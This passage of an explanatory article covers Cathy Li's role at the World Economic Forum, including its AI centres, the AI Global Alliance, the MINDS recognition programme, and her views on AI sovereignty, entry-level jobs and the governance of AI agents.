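The remainder became the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, which covers robotics, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. It has more than 125 business partners, according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation*. Jurgens heads it and the Centre for Cybersecurity, and he also oversees the network of affiliated centres, according to his biography alongside the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*. The network kept the Fourth Industrial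 Revolution name, so "C4IR" has meant the affiliates since the split, and Li no longer works in a centre of that name.

The split was in practice a promotion for Li, who went from leading one field within Jurgens's centre to leading her own centre, though she stayed on the same management tier. Her new role did not include all of her earlier work. In 2024 she had named digital trust as one of her responsibilities, but in September 2026 the World Economic Forum did not list that initiative under any of its three technology centres. Her title also no longer included "metaverse". The Forum's remaining work on that subject is probably in the Connected Future Initiative, which studies how AI and headset technology could change the internet.

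### Stephan Mergenthaler's role

Li and Mergenthaler, who outranks her, are both senior managers with responsibility for AI. The World Economic Forum's list of June 2025 still gave his title as Head of Artificial Intelligence. According to Coursera's *Stephan Mergenthaler*, he oversees the Forum's "global portfolio of AI initiatives", so his job goes beyond its own computer systems.

Most likely, Li runs the centre and Mergenthaler oversees its work from a more senior position. He spoke for the Forum in June 2026 when it announced the latest winners of MINDS, an AI recognition programme in Li's centre. If Mergenthaler does oversee the centre, he replaced Jurgens as Li's superior.

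By September 2026 the Forum had dropped "Head of Artificial Intelligence" from Mergenthaler's entry. The same list omits the areas of responsibility of most other managing directors and gives no centre for Jurgens, though he heads two, so the change is not evidence that Mergenthaler had handed responsibility for AI to Li.

### The European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris

The European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris is separate from Li's centre, despite the similar name. The World Economic Forum (2025) announced it on 27 February 2025, months before Li's new title appeared. The Forum's partner was VivaTech, which runs a technology fair in Paris. The European centre is an affiliate in the C4IR network and is meant to support research, start-ups and the use of AI across Europe.

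The partners planned to launch it in 2025, but at Davos in January 2026 the Forum counted it among five new network centres. Onyeagoro (2026) reported that the other four were in Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates.

Li has promoted the Paris centre but has not headed it. In *How can we take AI to the edge of possibility?*, Li and Caruana Galizia (2025) presented the centre in March 2025 while arguing that AI was underused and that unequal access would widen the digital divide. Caruana Galizia is the Forum's head of Europe and Eurasia. The alliance that Li oversees was also due to support the centre. Jurgens spoke for the Forum at the announcement, which fits his responsibility for the network.

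### The centre's pillars, initiatives and partners

The Geneva centre has three "pillars", according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence*. One is adoption, which means helping organisations move from AI trials to large-scale use with measurable results. Another is preparing countries through digital infrastructure, partnerships and long-term strategies. The third is trustworthy technology and governance, including safety, transparency and accountability.

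The four programmes from C4IR carry out this work. The Technology Convergence Initiative studies what happens when technologies combine, as AI and robotics do in an automated laboratory. Its staff have identified 23 promising combinations in eight fields and maintain an index that rates the maturity of 246 technology components. By September 2026 the centre also had a Global Regulatory Innovation Platform, where regulators and companies discuss flexible rules for new technology. The platform probably grew out of a regulatory innovation agreement that the Forum signed with the United Arab Emirates in January 2025.

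The Forum credits the centre with more than 200 business partners, 20 governments and 70 start-ups and other innovators. These figures are hard to interpret because the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* puts the number of public and private partners in the centre's programmes at over 400, and the alliance alone has more than 600 organisations. The Forum must be counting different things. It also does not explain what a government has to do to count as "engaged", which could mean anything from attending one meeting to adopting a policy.

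### From AI Governance Alliance to AI Global Alliance

The Forum renamed the AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance in autumn 2025. Li's biography on the Forum's Japanese site still used the old name in September, and the version published with the Forum's *How can we take AI to the edge of possibility?* used the new one by the start of November. The Forum has since applied the new name retroactively in its timeline, which dates the launch of the "AI Global Alliance" to June 2023.

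The alliance's work changed more than its new name suggests, mostly before the renaming. It began with three tracks and now has seven, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*. These cover industry, governance and regulation, advanced AI systems, regional competitiveness, companies built around AI, energy, and MINDS. At least the energy work and MINDS were under way before the renaming. Li had already said in 2024 that the alliance was "not just about governance", so the new name reflected an earlier shift towards adoption.

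The work still includes governance. Scientists and AI producers in the advanced systems track work on technical safeguards, while policymakers and regulators have their own track. The Forum now reports over 1,200 individual members in the alliance, about twice as many as in early 2025. By September 2026 the alliance had added a community for chief AI officers in business and government.

A steering committee advises on and reviews the alliance's publications. The World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* lists members including executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Qualcomm, ministers such as Rwanda's Paula Ingabire, and an Oxford professor of cybersecurity. The list may be out of date, since it calls Orit Gadiesh the chairman of the consulting firm Bain, where she was chair emeritus by May 2025. However, companies that sell AI models have a say in guidance on how to govern them, so the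 concern about industry influence from the alliance's early years still applies.

### The MINDS programme

The Forum runs MINDS (Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, Deployable Solutions) with Accenture to recognise uses of AI that already produce results. According to IT-Online, it opened for nominations as Frontier MINDS in January 2025, when Li still had her old title. The Forum announced the first 18 solutions that June at its summer meeting in Tianjin, China. They ranged from improving train operations to widening access to medical diagnosis.

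Organisations can apply twice a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Application Process*. They first complete a survey about their work and the problem that led to it. Forum staff then shortlist applicants and invite them to a deeper review. An independent council of business executives and industry experts also assesses the entries, according to China Daily's *World Economic Forum announces 'AI Solutions Stars', nearly half from China* (2026). After two rounds, nearly half of the solutions came from China, which may reflect who applied more than where AI works best.

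The World Economic Forum (2026) announced a third group, of 26 organisations, on 2 June 2026. Li and a colleague, Basso, gave the number as 16 in an article for the World Economic Forum (2026) that month. The figures probably differ because 26 organisations produced 16 solutions. The Forum's totals for the programme differ in the same way, with 49 "transformations" and 74 "champions" from over 350 applications.

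Li and Basso wrote that companies were adopting AI faster than evidence of its benefits was appearing, and that MINDS existed to close the gap. The programme can partly do this, since a hospital considering a diagnostic tool can learn from another that uses one. But the winners cannot show how often AI projects fail or what a typical company gains, because companies whose projects failed have little reason to apply. Accenture also sells AI consulting, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, is a Forum trustee. Accenture and the Forum both benefit when AI looks successful, so independent checks on the applicants' figures are important.

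### National sovereignty and entry-level jobs

In an interview with Euronews at the end of the Davos meeting, on 24 January 2026, Li spoke mainly about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control and govern its own AI. Davies reported in *AI sovereignty requires partnerships, not isolation, says World Economic Forum’s AI chief* that Li wanted to move away from full national ownership and "more towards strategic interdependence". Under this approach, a country invests in what it does well and relies on chosen partners for the rest. She argued that most countries could not build every layer of the technology themselves and that trying to would be bad for the planet.

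Li offered cross-border partnerships in Europe as a model and praised the continent's talent, regulation and industry. She acknowledged that many European start-ups find it easier to enter the American market than to expand across the European Union. This difficulty weakens her example somewhat, because close political ties have not yet given these companies a single market.

The case against interdependence is that a partner can withdraw. Jurgens, who also rejects full sovereignty, begins his article with the nearly $12 billion the United States is spending to reproduce advanced Taiwanese chip production in Arizona, which he considers a straightforward answer only "in theory". Still, the spending shows that even a country with many allies can see dependence on one supplier as a serious danger. Li's approach suits countries that have something their partners need, but a poor country that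 rents foreign computing power has much less protection if the supplier cuts it off.

In the same interview Li told corporate leaders who planned to replace entry-level workers with AI that doing so was "the biggest mistake you will make". She thought companies should pair young employees, whom she called "AI-native", with experienced managers. Digital Watch's *Davos 2026 reveals competing visions for AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted at Davos that AI would disrupt entry-level white-collar jobs, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected new kinds of work.

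Li was giving advice and Amodei was making a forecast, so both could be right. A company that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff, as Li's argument implies. But it can save money now and later hire people other companies have trained. If many companies do this, the jobs disappear even though business as a whole would be better off keeping them, and Li's appeal to companies' self-interest does not solve that problem.

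### The pace of deployment and the governance of AI agents

Li distinguishes between how fast AI improves and how fast organisations put it to use. In January she said that one year of human life was becoming almost like 100 years in AI. On 29 May she told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that deployment would be a "multi-year journey" (*WEF*, 2026).

This is more cautious than her round-up of the previous year. Under the heading "No sector left untouched", Li (2025) wrote in *From experimentation to infrastructure* that AI had become firmly embedded across industries. Muhammad Sohail, a lecturer at Vilnius University of Applied Sciences, was more sceptical in the World Economic Forum's *Beyond the AI pilot* (2026), arguing that adoption had surged while labour productivity remained largely flat outside a few specialised sectors, and that companies had to redesign how they work instead of just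 buying software. His evidence fits Li's statement in May better than her round-up, because a company can use AI in every department before it gains much from it.

Her articles in 2026 also covered AI agents, systems that plan tasks and use software tools to carry them out for a person. An agent with access to a bank account could make a wrong payment itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until someone acts on it. According to an article on her World Economic Forum page, agents bring new problems of governance and security, and people will have to define how autonomous they should be. A Japanese version of the article appeared on 19 March. In May the alliance published a guide to authorising agents and expanding their use.

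Deciding in advance what an agent may do will not prevent every failure. According to Digital Watch, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued at Davos that societies have little experience of managing life alongside AI and should prepare ways to correct mistakes. For agents, that would mean being able to stop them and undo their actions as well as limit their permissions.

Li has also kept up her earlier interest in online safety. An article on her Forum page for Safer Internet Day in February 2026 said that 64% of teenagers were using AI chatbots and that the technology was making online harms faster, more widespread and more realistic. Another, in June, supported "safety by design", under which companies look for possible harms while developing a product. The digital safety coalition had promoted the same idea in its 2023 principles, before most of her work on AI.
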